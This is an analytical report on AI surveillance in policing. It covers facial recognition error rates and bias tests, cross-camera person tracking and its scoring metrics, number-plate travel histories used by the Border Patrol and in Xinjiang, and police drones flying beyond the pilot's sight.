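The Met's results are much better than those in the invented example. Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each deployment, all at a threshold of 0.64. The 295 deployments from 6 January to 16 October add up to about 4.65 million faces, 2,878 alerts and 1,496 arrests. The Met recorded 17 of the alerts as false, which is about 0.6 per cent of alerts, or one false alert for roughly every 270,000 faces.

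The share of alerts that are wrong is low because the false-alert rate is about 27 times lower than in the example and because the police choose streets where they expect to find wanted people. About one face in 1,600 set off a correct alert, compared with one in 11,000 in the example.

Since the Met began using the technology operationally, the share of alerts that are false has fallen from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025, according to South West Londoner. The 2020 figure comes from only a handful of alerts, but a fall of that size is unlikely to be chance. Better software and a stricter threshold probably both contributed.

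The log has weaknesses. It counts about 50 "unconfirmed" alerts as true, and some of them could be mistakes. If all of them were, the share of alerts that are false would rise only to about 2.3 per cent. Some rows are faulty, such as one for Bromley that lists seven alerts and four arrests but classes none of the alerts as true or false. The number of faces is an estimate, and someone who walks past twice may be counted twice. Published totals of faces scanned in 2025 range from "more than three million" in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* to the 4.2 million that Biometric Update attributes to the police. The share of alerts that are false is more reliable than the rate per face because it does not depend on an estimate of crowd size.

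A correct match does not always lead to an arrest. Nearly half of the alerts led to some other outcome or to no action. Some watchlists include people under court-imposed conditions, who may turn out to be complying when an officer stops them. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* quotes the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, as saying that the force routinely found it might make 15 arrests in a two-hour operation. The 2026 log suggests that he exaggerated, since no deployment shorter than three hours produced more than nine arrests.

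The log has no column for missed detections, because nobody knows how many there were. Counting them takes a controlled test.

### Tests of accuracy and demographic bias

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested an NEC system for the police and published the results in 2023. About 400 volunteers on the watchlist walked past cameras among ordinary crowds, so the testers knew when the system should have found a match. At a match threshold of 0.60, the system identified 89 per cent of the volunteers. It wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 faces, and one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. The rate was higher with the longer list because each passer-by was compared with ten times as many faces.

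The Met's stricter threshold of 0.64 probably explains part of its much lower false-alert rate, although the Met may also use newer software than NPL tested. At 0.64 the software must also miss more people than it would at 0.60, but the log cannot show how many.

At a threshold of 0.60, NPL found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups. At lower thresholds, the system wrongly flagged Black people significantly more often than white or Asian people. The Met has cited the NPL work as showing no significant bias, but Biometric Update notes that others dispute this reading. The critics have a point, because a strict threshold produces so few false matches that a test can easily miss a real difference between groups. A strict threshold still helps every group, because even a group with twice the risk that others face would be wrongly flagged less often than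 at a lower threshold.

The Metropolitan Police recorded 2,077 facial recognition alerts in the year to September 2025 and classified ten as false, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Cameras Invent A Journey Nobody Took*. Officers approached six of those ten people and arrested none. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten were Black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

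Whether the imbalance is statistically significant depends on the comparison group. About 13.5 per cent of Londoners were Black in the 2021 census. If ten false alerts fell at random on a crowd with that make-up, eight or more would fall on Black people only about four times in a million. The police often use the cameras in areas where the share is higher, but it would have to be about half before chance alone produced such a result more than one time in twenty. The Met's explanation therefore holds only if Black people made up an unusually large share of the crowds it scanned, or if it compared the alerts with another group, such as the people on its watchlists.

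The makeup of the watchlist could also make false alerts more common for some groups, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. People tend to look more like others of the same ethnicity, age and sex. If young Black men are over-represented on the list, a young Black man walking past will closely resemble more of the people on it than a white pensioner will, so he is more likely to trigger a false alert. Testing the software alone would not reveal this. Close relatives are even harder to tell apart, and the Met's system once mistook a youth worker, Shaun Thompson, for his brother, according to LBC.

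Some police software in Britain has shown much larger differences. NPL also tested a program by the German company Cognitec that forces used to search for faces in stored images, and the results were published in December 2025. At one setting, it produced false matches in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9 per cent. The searches did not involve live cameras, so these rates do not directly measure the accuracy of the Met's vans, but they show that error rates depend heavily on which program a force buys. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the Home Office plans to make a newer program, by Idemia, available to forces in 2027. The Home Office says independent testing found that program highly accurate and free of bias.

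The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, runs the largest comparison of face recognition vendors as a continuing test. In 2018 it found that the best programs failed in about 0.2 per cent of searches in a database of 26.6 million photographs, down from 4 per cent four years earlier. In 2019 it studied demographic effects in 189 programs. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many programs made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. In database searches, African American women had the highest rates of false matches. The differences varied widely between programs, and NIST could not detect any in an NEC program for searching databases.

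These results are several years old, and the leading programs have improved since. They also come mostly from still photographs, many of them posed. People in the street look down at their phones, wear hats and walk behind one another, so a program that almost never fails on police photographs will miss more people there. The NIST tests are good evidence of which programs are better, but a street trial like NPL's gives a better idea of how well a program will work for a police force.

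### Fixed cameras with no van

The Met usually runs live facial recognition from a marked van, which carries the cameras and computers and parks in a busy street. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the force instead tried mounting cameras on lampposts and buildings in Croydon, south London. Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* reports 15 cameras.

During the pilot's 24 operations, more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras and police made 173 arrests, one every 35 minutes, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. One alert was false, and officers briefly stopped someone before letting them go. Partway through the pilot, the Met told Computer Weekly that officers were finding wanted people in less than half the time they needed with a van.

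With permanently installed cameras, the person monitoring the feed can sit in an office instead of a van in the street, and the van can go elsewhere. The Met still sends officers to respond to alerts, and it says it switches the cameras on only while officers are there. It made 173 arrests, one for every 35 minutes of operation, so the cameras were on for about 100 hours, or a little over 2 per cent of the six months.

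The arrest rate is weak evidence that fixed cameras work better than vans, because Croydon's town centre was already a productive place to use the technology. In Brixton, three deployments in 2026, presumably with vans, produced 43 arrests in just under 20 hours, or one every 28 minutes. The Met reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent from the same period a year earlier. The cameras were off nearly all the time, and without a comparison to a similar area that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall they caused.

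A camera on a lamppost looks much like any other, so it also makes police face scanning less obvious than a marked van does. Computer Weekly described the pilot as the Met's first covert deployment. The Met disputes the implication, saying that officers engaged with the public throughout. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the force now plans fixed cameras for Soho and the West End by the end of 2026, and Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports that those on Oxford Street are due in December.

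Metropolitan Police policy limits the hours when lamppost cameras can operate. A van can operate only while its crew is on duty, but a lamppost camera could run all night if the force changed that policy. It would then raise alerts when no officer was near enough to respond. Those alerts would be useful mainly as a record of where someone had been, rather than for catching a wanted person in the street.

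### Hong Kong's SmartView network

Hong Kong police activated facial recognition on 16 November 2026 in SmartView, a network of street cameras that dates from 2024. The Standard's *Police to activate facial recognition on SmartView security cameras next week* (2026) reports that the network has about 5,000 police cameras and some 6,000 feeds from other public bodies, with a target of roughly 60,000 cameras by 2028. According to Biometric Update's *Hong Kong to activate AI facial recognition across expanding SmartView network*, at least four shopping malls have agreed to connect their cameras, and they do not have to tell shoppers they have done so.

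Officers can use facial recognition to search stored footage for a face within a chosen period, or to have the network alert them when a missing person or person of interest appears on a camera. The live function is more like London's system, but it covers many places at once. The police keep footage for up to 31 days and facial recognition records, which include images, times and locations, for up to 180 days.

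The main human check comes before a search begins, when an officer of at least inspector rank must approve it. The search must serve a purpose such as crime prevention, public safety or national security, and the officers involved must justify its scope. Police commissioner Joe Chow has said that all such tools need checks and balances to prevent abuse, and that the priority is finding missing people and solving serious crimes, according to Hoje Macau's *HK* (2026). These safeguards govern whom the police may look for, but they do not ensure that someone checks each match before officers act on it, which is what the instruction to London's officers is meant to do.

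The scope of a search also largely determines how many false alerts it causes. Suppose each of the 5,000 police cameras sees 5,000 faces a day, and the software performs as well as London's. A watchlist of 18,000 would cause about 90 false alerts a day across the city, while a watchlist of ten would cause one about every three weeks. With 60,000 cameras, the long watchlist would cause more than a thousand a day. An inspector who insists on a narrow search therefore protects passers-by from mistakes as well as from unnecessary surveillance.

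The police say that for now they will activate the technology for specific searches rather than run it continuously on every camera, because they lack the computing power. That is a weak safeguard in the long run, since computing gets cheaper, and a rule would be more reassuring.

Hong Kong's error rate is unknown outside the force. When reporters asked whether the system could recognize people in masks or disguises, Chow declined to give its technical parameters and limitations because criminals might exploit them. That is a reasonable ground for withholding details about disguises, but not the number of false alerts, which London publishes, along with its threshold, for every deployment. Hong Kong police credit SmartView with helping to solve nearly 2,200 cases, a figure repeated in The Straits Times' *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network*, but those cases came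 before facial recognition was activated, so they are evidence only that the cameras are useful.

### Alerts to officers' phones in New Orleans

The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that Project NOLA, a non-profit that operates a large crime-camera network in New Orleans, had put live facial recognition on more than 200 cameras. The software compared passers-by with a watchlist that the non-profit maintained. When it found a match, an app automatically sent the person's identity and location to police officers' phones. The arrangement began in early 2023 and contributed to dozens of arrests.

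The software did the same job as in London, but people had different roles. In London, the police draw up a watchlist for each deployment, and a team that includes officers assigned to respond waits for alerts. In New Orleans, the police did not control the list, and an alert could reach an officer on patrol who was busy with something else. The officer still decided whether to stop the person, but nobody had to examine the match before the alert arrived. The city's rules for ordinary facial recognition searches did provide for such a check, by trained examiners at a state centre.

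The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the automatic alerts in April 2025 while the department reviewed whether they complied with city law. The department had left the resulting arrests out of its required reports to the city council on facial recognition. New Orleans therefore has no equivalent of the London log, and nobody can calculate from public records what share of the alerts on officers' phones were false.

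## Following people and vehicles across cameras and records

The alerts in New Orleans showed an officer where someone was at one moment. To work out where that person came from or went next, a system has to connect the sighting with others, either by comparing pictures from different cameras or by searching stored records for the same number plate. Both methods can reconstruct a route that nobody watched, and searching plate records can also pick out people no officer was looking for.

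### From one view to the next

Following someone within one camera's view is fairly easy because little changes between frames. At 30 frames a second, a person walking at 1.4 metres a second moves less than five centimetres from one frame to the next, so software can usually link the two sightings by position alone. It makes mistakes mainly in crowds, where people pass in front of one another.

Position stops helping once the person walks out of view. If the next camera is 100 metres away, they might reach it in just over a minute, after half an hour in a shop, or never. The software has to decide whether somebody who appears there is the person who left. Researchers call this *re-identification*, although it normally establishes only that two sightings show the same person, not who that person is.

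Tracking is much easier when cameras overlap, because two of them can record a person in the same spot at the same moment. *CalibFree* (2026) presents a method for tracking across cameras and includes tests with four to six overlapping indoor cameras and 28 people. Streets, stations and hospitals usually have gaps between cameras.

### Matching by clothes, build and gait

Re-identification works much like face matching, but it uses the whole figure and compares it with people seen on other cameras instead of a watchlist. A clear view of the face helps, but the face is often too small or turned away, so the software relies on clothing, build and gait, which is the way a person walks. Measuring gait requires a series of frames that show how the body's outline changes over a stride. Timing can also rule out a match, because a person can't walk 100 metres between cameras in ten seconds.

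Clothing helps a system recognize someone for a few minutes, but it is a poor clue the next day because people change clothes. *SAS-VPReID* (2026) describes three ways to handle this. Developers can train the network to ignore clothes, have it rely on other physical traits, or fit a three-dimensional model to the body and compare its shape. These methods often need sharp images, and blur or low resolution can make them fail. At night, clothes are hard to distinguish because the whole body can look uniformly bright in infrared images, according to *CMCC-ReID* (2026). Most research has studied changes in clothing and lighting separately, but a system that follows someone for days has to handle both.

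Some researchers now add a general-purpose AI model that can interpret pictures. In *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (2026), the model receives a picture of one person and a numbered set of candidates that an ordinary system has retrieved. It is instructed to compare body shape, build, skin tone, gender and apparent age, and to consider style of dress only if unsure. These traits change less often than clothing, but many people share them.

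The instructions also require the model to rank every candidate, so someone comes first even if the right person is absent. That is acceptable in a test that always includes the right person. On a real street the person may have left, a situation that research such as *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification* (2026) addresses. A system used on the street needs a threshold below which it reports that it has lost the person.

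### False joins and broken routes

Re-identification software can wrongly combine two people's movements into one route or split one person's route in two. Eurasia Review gives a hypothetical example of the first error in a hospital. At 8:14 a camera records someone entering the pharmacy, and at 8:20 another records a nurse crossing the lobby. No camera covers the corridor between the two areas. If the software matches them as the same person, a security officer will see a route in which the nurse leaves the pharmacy, although neither camera recorded that.

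An officer who checks the footage may not discover the mistake, because both clips are genuine and the error is in the link between them. The officer has to compare the two people and consider what could have happened in the missing six minutes. Eurasia Review proposes that systems show the last verified sighting, the first new one and the interval between them, so the officer would at least know where to look.

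A broken route, in which the system fails to link sightings of the same person, is less dangerous to bystanders than a false join, which links sightings of different people. But it can hide a real intruder, who appears in the records as two people with unremarkable movements. Requiring a closer resemblance before linking two sightings reduces false joins but increases broken routes. A hospital might accept more false joins when looking for a lost patient than when deciding whether to discipline a nurse.

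Small error rates add up over a long route. Suppose each link between cameras is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent. The chance that a route of ten links is wholly right is then

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If each link from one camera or record to the next is right 95 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, about four in ten routes with ten links will contain at least one mistake. With twenty links, only 36 per cent of routes would be entirely right. For 95 per cent of ten-link routes to be entirely right, each link would have to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time.

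Errors are unlikely to be independent in practice, because some people are easier to follow than others. Suppose half the people in a station dress distinctively and the software links them correctly 99 per cent of the time, while the other half wear dark coats and are linked correctly 91 per cent of the time. About 90 per cent of the distinctive people's ten-link routes would be wholly right, compared with 39 per cent for the people in dark coats. The average accuracy of 95 per cent per link would not show this difference.

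A false join also makes the later sightings wrong. If the software switches to a stranger at the third link, every sighting after that belongs to the wrong person, even if the software follows the stranger without error.

### What tracking scores measure

Researchers usually summarize tracking performance in a single score, and the common scores count these errors in surprising ways. Two simple hypothetical tests illustrate this, each with 100 frames of video in which the software locates everyone perfectly. In the first, one person is present throughout, but the software gives them a new label after frame 60, which breaks the route. In the second, one person appears for the first 60 frames and another for the last 40, and the software gives both the same label, which is a false join.

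The score called *IDF1* measures how much of the time the software keeps the right label on the right person. It pairs each real person with at most one computed track, choosing the pairs that overlap most. As *MOTChallenge* (2020) defines it,

IDF1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

Here *TP* is the number of sightings in which the system gives a person the track paired with them. *FP* is the number of reported sightings that fall outside these pairings, and *FN* is the number of real sightings that fall outside them. In both tests, *TP* is 60 and *FP* and *FN* are each 40, so IDF1 is 120/200, or 60 per cent.

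*HOTA* (Luiten, Ošep and colleagues, 2020) proposed Higher Order Tracking Accuracy, a score that gives equal weight to finding people and to linking the sightings. It is the square root of the product of detection accuracy and association accuracy. Detection is perfect in both tests, so its accuracy is 1. Association accuracy is an average over all sightings. Each sighting's score is the number of sightings that the person's real route and the computed track share, divided by the number that appear in either. In both tests, 60 sightings score 0.6 and 40 score 0.4, so association accuracy is 0.52 and HOTA is about 0.72. The full score repeats this calculation for stricter and looser standards of how closely the positions must agree.

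An older score, MOTA, is 1 minus the ratio of errors (missed people, false detections and changes of label) to real sightings. The table compares the scores.

| Score | Broken route | False join |
|---|---|---|
| MOTA | 99% | 100% |
| IDF1 | 60% | 60% |
| HOTA | 72% | 72% |
| Association recall (part of HOTA) | 52% | 100% |
| Association precision (part of HOTA) | 100% | 52% |

The false join gets a perfect MOTA score because, as Luiten and colleagues point out, MOTA counts a change only when a real person's label changes, and here each person had one label throughout. IDF1 and HOTA penalize the false join, but by the same amount as the broken route. Only the two components of HOTA in the last rows show which error occurred, so a hospital or police force buying a system should ask for those.

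High scores on single-camera tests are also weak evidence that software can follow someone through a building. MOTChallenge, a widely used benchmark, tests tracking one video at a time. According to Eurasia Review, it counts someone who leaves the view and returns as a new person, so software isn't penalized for failing to recognize them. The US standards institute NIST left tracking across successive cameras out of the original scope of its video face recognition test, according to the same article.

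*Calibration-Free 3D Multi-Camera People Tracking for Indoor Environment* (2026) uses a multi-camera test with 953 cameras in 90 scenes and 2,491 people. Each scene has about 28 people on average, far fewer than pass through a large station, where many more will look alike. The 95 per cent in the ten-link example is therefore an assumption, and a buyer can find the real figure only by testing a system where it will be used.

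### Flock's Condor cameras

Flock Safety, an American company best known for number-plate readers, also sells a pan-tilt-zoom camera called Condor that follows people. Flock Safety's *New AI Video Analytics Features* (2024) describes a setting called Guardian Mode, in which the camera finds people and vehicles, zooms in and follows their movements with no operator present. A separate feature alerts staff when somebody enters a restricted area out of hours. Atlas of Surveillance's *Albany Police Department* lists 159 Condor cameras in Albany, Georgia, as of September 2025.

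Flock left at least 60 of these cameras streaming to the internet without a password, so the public could see them at work. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* describes how a reporter stood at a junction in Bakersfield, California, and watched himself live on his phone. One camera zoomed in on a woman walking her dog. Another, on a path near Atlanta, followed a man on rollerblades, who appeared on a second exposed camera a few minutes later.

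Within each view, the software chose whom to follow and moved the camera. The journalists themselves recognized the rollerblader across the two views, and the report gives no indication that the software connected his appearances.

This distinction may explain an apparent contradiction in Flock's statements. The same announcement that advertises following people automatically also says that the system "captures fixed points in time, not continuous tracking". KWQC (2026), an Iowa television station, reported that Flock denies that its cameras track people, but that the company's training videos show police tracking suspects "from location to location to location". Flock's denial is defensible if it means that the system does not automatically follow a person from one camera to the next. It is wrong about a single camera, because turning a camera to keep a walking person in view is tracking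 in the ordinary sense.

404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* describes a feature called FreeForm, in which an officer types a description such as "person on skateboard" and the software finds matching footage, sometimes across hundreds of cameras. Some searches mentioned the target's race. The officer chooses the description, and the software selects the passers-by who fit it. A search for "heavy-set male with a black and white hat" may return several men, and the officer has to work out which of them, if any, is the right one.

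### Travel histories from number plates

Vehicles are much easier to follow than pedestrians because each carries a unique number plate. A number-plate reader photographs a passing car, and software converts the plate into text and stores it with the place, date and time. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, police systems check the plate against lists of stolen cars and missing people. ASIS cites an estimate that about 40 per cent of American law enforcement agencies used the technology by 2022.

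A match with such a list concerns one car at one moment. Selecting every stored record with the same plate and sorting them by time can also produce a travel history. Linking ten cameras a hundred miles apart is no harder than linking two on the same street, so the problem of the ten-link route largely disappears. A misread character usually leaves a gap in the history, but it can also add one car's journey to another's history. The plate doesn't identify who is driving the vehicle.

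How far a person's or vehicle's movements can be traced depends on how many agencies share their records and how long they keep them. Thousands of agencies in 49 states can search and share Flock's data across jurisdictions, according to Fortune (2026). Dozens of cities and agencies have stopped working with the company amid concern about immigration enforcement and officers searching for personal reasons. Flock says it will make a set of optional safeguards mandatory by 1 January 2027. The ACLU of South Dakota, a civil liberties group, warns that one of the changes, "Evidence Mode", could make matters worse if it preserves all the data a search covers rather than only the records police need for a case.

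In an ordinary search of these records, an officer already has a plate and wants to know where the car has been. But if the software searches everyone's histories for journeys that look suspicious, it selects people itself.

### From a flagged journey to a roadside stop

*Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, revealed that the US Border Patrol has built such a system. Tau and Burke interviewed eight former officials with direct knowledge of the programme and reviewed thousands of pages of court and government documents. They describe in some detail how the system gets from camera to driver.

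The Border Patrol tracks vehicles with a network of licence-plate readers along highways, many of them hidden in traffic barrels. The network covers border areas in several states and extends to cities such as Phoenix and Detroit. The Border Patrol has also had access to readers belonging to the Drug Enforcement Administration, local police and private companies, including at one time at least 1,600 of Flock's in 22 states. Flock said in 2025 that it had paused its pilot programmes with the Border Patrol.

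An algorithm then examines each vehicle's origin, destination and route. It flags unusual patterns, such as a quick trip to the border region and back or a route that seems to avoid a checkpoint. The reporters could not establish how the algorithm defines a quick trip or an unusual route. A simple version might flag any car that comes within 50 miles of the border and heads home within a day, which would catch some smugglers but also many people visiting family.

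A person inspects the flag. Intelligence units in several Border Patrol sectors analyse plate data, and if agents find a journey suspicious, they may tip off local police, sometimes in a WhatsApp group. A local officer looks for a lawful reason to stop the car, such as speeding or a dangling air freshener, then questions the driver and may search the vehicle. Officers call this a "whisper" or "wall" stop because the traffic offence conceals the tip. One deputy testified that he typically wrote "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports.

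In 2022, sheriff's deputies near San Antonio stopped Alek Schott, a Houston man who had stayed overnight in Carrizo Springs, about 80 miles from the border, and met a colleague there for business. They held him for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. In February 2025, after a request from the Border Patrol, an officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who was delivering parcels for a small trucking firm, for driving at 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. The search found no contraband, but the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges, and the firm estimates it spent $20,000 on lawyers.

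It is unclear whether software or a person first chose these two drivers. According to court records, federal agents observed Schott's trip, but software could have flagged it automatically or an agent could have found it by searching. The group chats show agents and deputies swapping tips about short trips, so people chose some of the targets. In general, the algorithm can flag a driver, but an agent decides whether to share the name and an officer decides whether to make the stop.

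Some accounts of the programme leave out the agent. A letter from Senator Markey's office to the head of CBP, the Border Patrol's parent agency, describes only an algorithm that identifies a "suspicious" vehicle and officers who then stop it. The Associated Press's evidence does not support such an automatic process. Even so, the agent may be a weak safeguard. The agent sees a journey that the software has already labelled unusual, the officer sees a tip from a federal agency, and both may be unaware of an innocent reason for the trip. Each may take the other's involvement as a sign that the suspicion is sound.

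Evidence on how often the suspicion is correct is limited and contradictory. A former agent in California claimed he found contraband 85 per cent of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official in another sector knew of no successful seizure based on travel patterns alone. After searching Schott's car, the deputy remarked that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", which Schott's lawyers take to mean that most searches find nothing. All three could be right about their own experience, since different people chose different cars. Settling the question would require counts of the cars the software flagged, those the police stopped and those that contained contraband.

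CBP says plate readers help it identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that strict policies, federal law and the Constitution govern their use. It declines to describe specific operations, citing national security. Secrecy makes the algorithm hard to correct, because a driver who believes an air freshener caused the stop has no reason to challenge the travel data. Schott learned the reason for the stop through a lawsuit. Senator Markey urged CBP to "immediately cease using" the system, according to *Public Interest Law Firm That Uncovered Federal Border Surveillance Scheme* (2025), a statement from the Institute for Justice, which represents Schott.

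### The Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang

Authorities in the Chinese region of Xinjiang had earlier used records in a similar way, with much worse consequences. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) combined data about the region's residents and flagged people for officials to investigate. According to SecurityWeek, the platform's sources included facial-recognition cameras, devices that detect phones over wifi, police checkpoints, bank records and home visits.

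Human Rights Watch (2019) learned how the system worked from a mobile app that officials used to communicate with it. The organization obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and reverse engineered it with a security company in Berlin to learn what it required officials to do. The app is strong evidence of what the authorities wanted to know about people, but weaker evidence of how often the system flagged someone or how accurate it was.

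The platform could flag people for behavior the authorities considered abnormal, such as using a phone registered to someone else, consuming an unusual amount of electricity, or leaving their home area without permission. None of this needs advanced AI, since a simple rule can check whether a phone's user is its registered owner. The app then prompted an official to investigate and report back. Human Rights Watch found that authorities detained some of the people flagged and sent them to political education camps and other facilities.

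The software therefore chose many of the targets, using criteria that officials had set, and officials decided what to do with them. According to leaked government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and placed another 706 in criminal detention, about two-thirds of those flagged. They may have judged the rest harmless or failed to find them. Handling thousands of cases in a week left officials little time to consider whether each person had done anything wrong.

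A list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, made public in December 2020, includes people the platform had flagged for lawful behaviour. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that arbitrary detention in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. The Chinese government rejects this, describes the camps as vocational training centres, and said in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated. The leaked records date from 2017 and 2018, so they do not show how the police use the platform today.

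## Drones and patrol cars that operate without a crew

A drone can follow people who walk out of a fixed camera's view. Between April 2025 and February 2026, more than 1,000 American police forces, fire departments and other emergency agencies obtained federal permission to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. Many want the drones for *drone as first responder* programmes, in which a drone reaches an incident before officers do. Software does much of the flying, but a person usually launches the drone and chooses whom it follows. The US Border Patrol is exploring drones that could launch automatically when a surveillance tower sends an alert.

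### A flight from call to dock

*A look at SFPD's new drone program* (Melendez and Myers, 2026) describes a police drone flight that journalists watched in San Francisco in March 2026. When a call came in about a stolen white minivan, an operator in the department's investigation centre followed it with a drone for several blocks. The operator told officers over the radio which lane the van was in and that only a driver was visible. When the van parked, undercover officers moved in.

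A drone flight can start with an emergency call, an alert from a plate reader, or a gunshot sensor, which uses microphones to detect and locate shots. After an emergency call, a dispatcher can send the drone while officers are still driving, as a Wired reporter explained in KQED's *Drones, Plate Readers, and AI Facial Recognition* (2026). A sensor could also launch the drone directly. CJTTEC, an American centre that evaluates criminal justice technology, uses "autonomous" for drones that an external sensor launches and sends to the scene, as distinct from flights that a remote pilot launches and operates.

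The drone sits in a dock, often on the roof of a public building. Once someone orders the launch, the dock opens, and software flies the drone to the address and steers it around obstacles. A remote pilot watches the video and can take over.

At the scene, someone has to find the right van. The pilot can steer by hand, or mark a target on the screen and let the software move the drone to keep it in the frame. Melendez and Myers write both that the operator guided the drone and that the drone tracked the van, so the flying was probably part manual and part automated. Beryl Lipton, a researcher at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, says that San Francisco's drones often lock onto number plates and people and navigate by themselves, according to The Appeal's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones*.

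Flock says its drones can read a license plate from up to 2,000 feet away, which would connect a vehicle to stored travel records. The FBI has asked companies about software that recognizes faces in live video from aircraft, though only as market research, according to Biometric Update's *FBI issues RFI on drones with real-time facial recognition, license plate readers*.

Officers on the ground decide whether to stop anyone. The drone then flies itself back to a dock to recharge. Recharging takes 40 minutes for a model made by Brinc, according to Police Magazine's *Brinc Announces Purpose-Built 911 Response Drone* (2024). If each flight lasts 20 minutes, one such drone can answer about one call an hour.

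### Permission to fly out of sight

Under US aviation law, each drone flight still has a pilot, who is responsible for avoiding other aircraft. Lipton says that the newer drones "don't have a pilot" and that often a person just manages the feed, which may be a fair description of the work.

The rules normally require pilots to see other aircraft for themselves, which a drone pilot working from across the city cannot do. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive this requirement if an agency has another way to prevent collisions. According to the FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization (CoW/A)* (2025), about 87 per cent of applicants fit a version of the waiver that keeps the drone below 200 feet or close to tall structures, where other aircraft rarely fly. The drone also carries a flashing light and a receiver that picks up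 the positions many aircraft broadcast. The other version allows flights up to 400 feet but requires radar or similar equipment to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their positions.

The FAA granted 976 waivers for drone first-responder programmes between 2018, when the first programme began, and April 2025, when the agency simplified the process. It granted even more between then and February 2026, EFF reports, as the rate rose from roughly 12 a month to roughly 100. Approval now takes about a week and lasts four years, according to *Obtain a Public Safety Part 91 BVLOS Waiver* (2026), a guide by Skydio, which makes police drones. Agencies can certify their own pilots.

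These figures count permissions, and EFF notes that some of the agencies have not started a programme. The FAA requires agencies to report accidents and other incidents but not routine flights, so it cannot readily say how many flights take place. The waivers let agencies avoid collisions by means other than the pilot's eyesight, and an agency could use one to fly a drone by hand, so The Appeal's description of them as permission to operate autonomous drones is misleading.

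Part 108, a general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, could eventually make many waivers unnecessary. It was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

### How many drones one pilot can supervise

The standard waiver assumes one pilot per drone, but in September 2025 the FAA let Las Vegas police put one pilot in charge of up to four. By March 2026 it had given multi-drone approvals to 13 more agencies, including the New York and San Francisco police, according to Skydio's *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* (2026). FAA officials say they judge each application separately and typically limit each pilot to about four drones, according to Zoldi's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*. In private security, Sunflower Labs (2026) says it has permission for six per pilot.

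Whether one pilot can manage four drones depends on how often each needs attention. If each needs the pilot for a share *a* of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two need the pilot at the same moment is

1 − (1 − *a*)⁴ − 4*a*(1 − *a*)³.

If one operator supervises four drones and each needs attention a tenth of the time, two or more will need it at once about 5 per cent of the time. If each needs attention a third of the time, the figure is 41 per cent. Supervising four drones is therefore practical only if software does most of the flying and following. These figures assume that each drone needs attention independently of the others, and the real ones are probably higher, because police sometimes send several drones to one incident and all of them may need attention when a suspect starts to run.

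Applicants must show that adding drones does not increase the risk of a midair collision or an injury on the ground. Zoldi reports that the FAA also expects pilots to remain aware of what is happening, but its main concern is safe flying. A pilot could meet that standard and still not notice that one of the four drones had switched to following a different white van.

The evidence on collisions comes largely from the manufacturer. Skydio's *Multi-Drone Operations* reports that software automatically resolved more than 4,500 potential conflicts between aircraft up to February 2026, with no reported failures. This is encouraging, but even if no failure went unreported, the record is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1 in 1,500. The conditions of each waiver would help outsiders judge the risk, but according to DroneXL (2026), they were not published with the March announcement.

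### What police use the drones for

San Francisco's police flew dozens of drone missions a month in mid-2024 and more than 600 in February 2026, according to flight logs that Melendez and Myers analysed. Stolen vehicles were the most common reason, followed by robbery, burglary, reports of a person with a gun, and car break-ins. The logs also show 274 training flights in January 2026. If the monthly totals include training, the drones' use in police work has grown less than the totals have.

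The logs contain little about what happened on each flight, but in June 2026 two security researchers found that the force was streaming video from its drones to an unprotected web address. They recorded about two days of the stream, including about three hours of flight, and gave the recording to Wired, which published its investigation on 13 July. The feeds had been open for months, according to *SFPD drone livestreams exposed operations online for months, investigation shows* (Bopp, 2026). The police said the link was for law enforcement only and that the researchers had obtained it improperly.

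The stream included pilots' names and email addresses, which suggests that an identifiable officer was responsible for each flight even if software did much of the flying. The San Francisco Police Department's draft *Department General Order 10.12* (2026) requires sworn officers to operate the drones.

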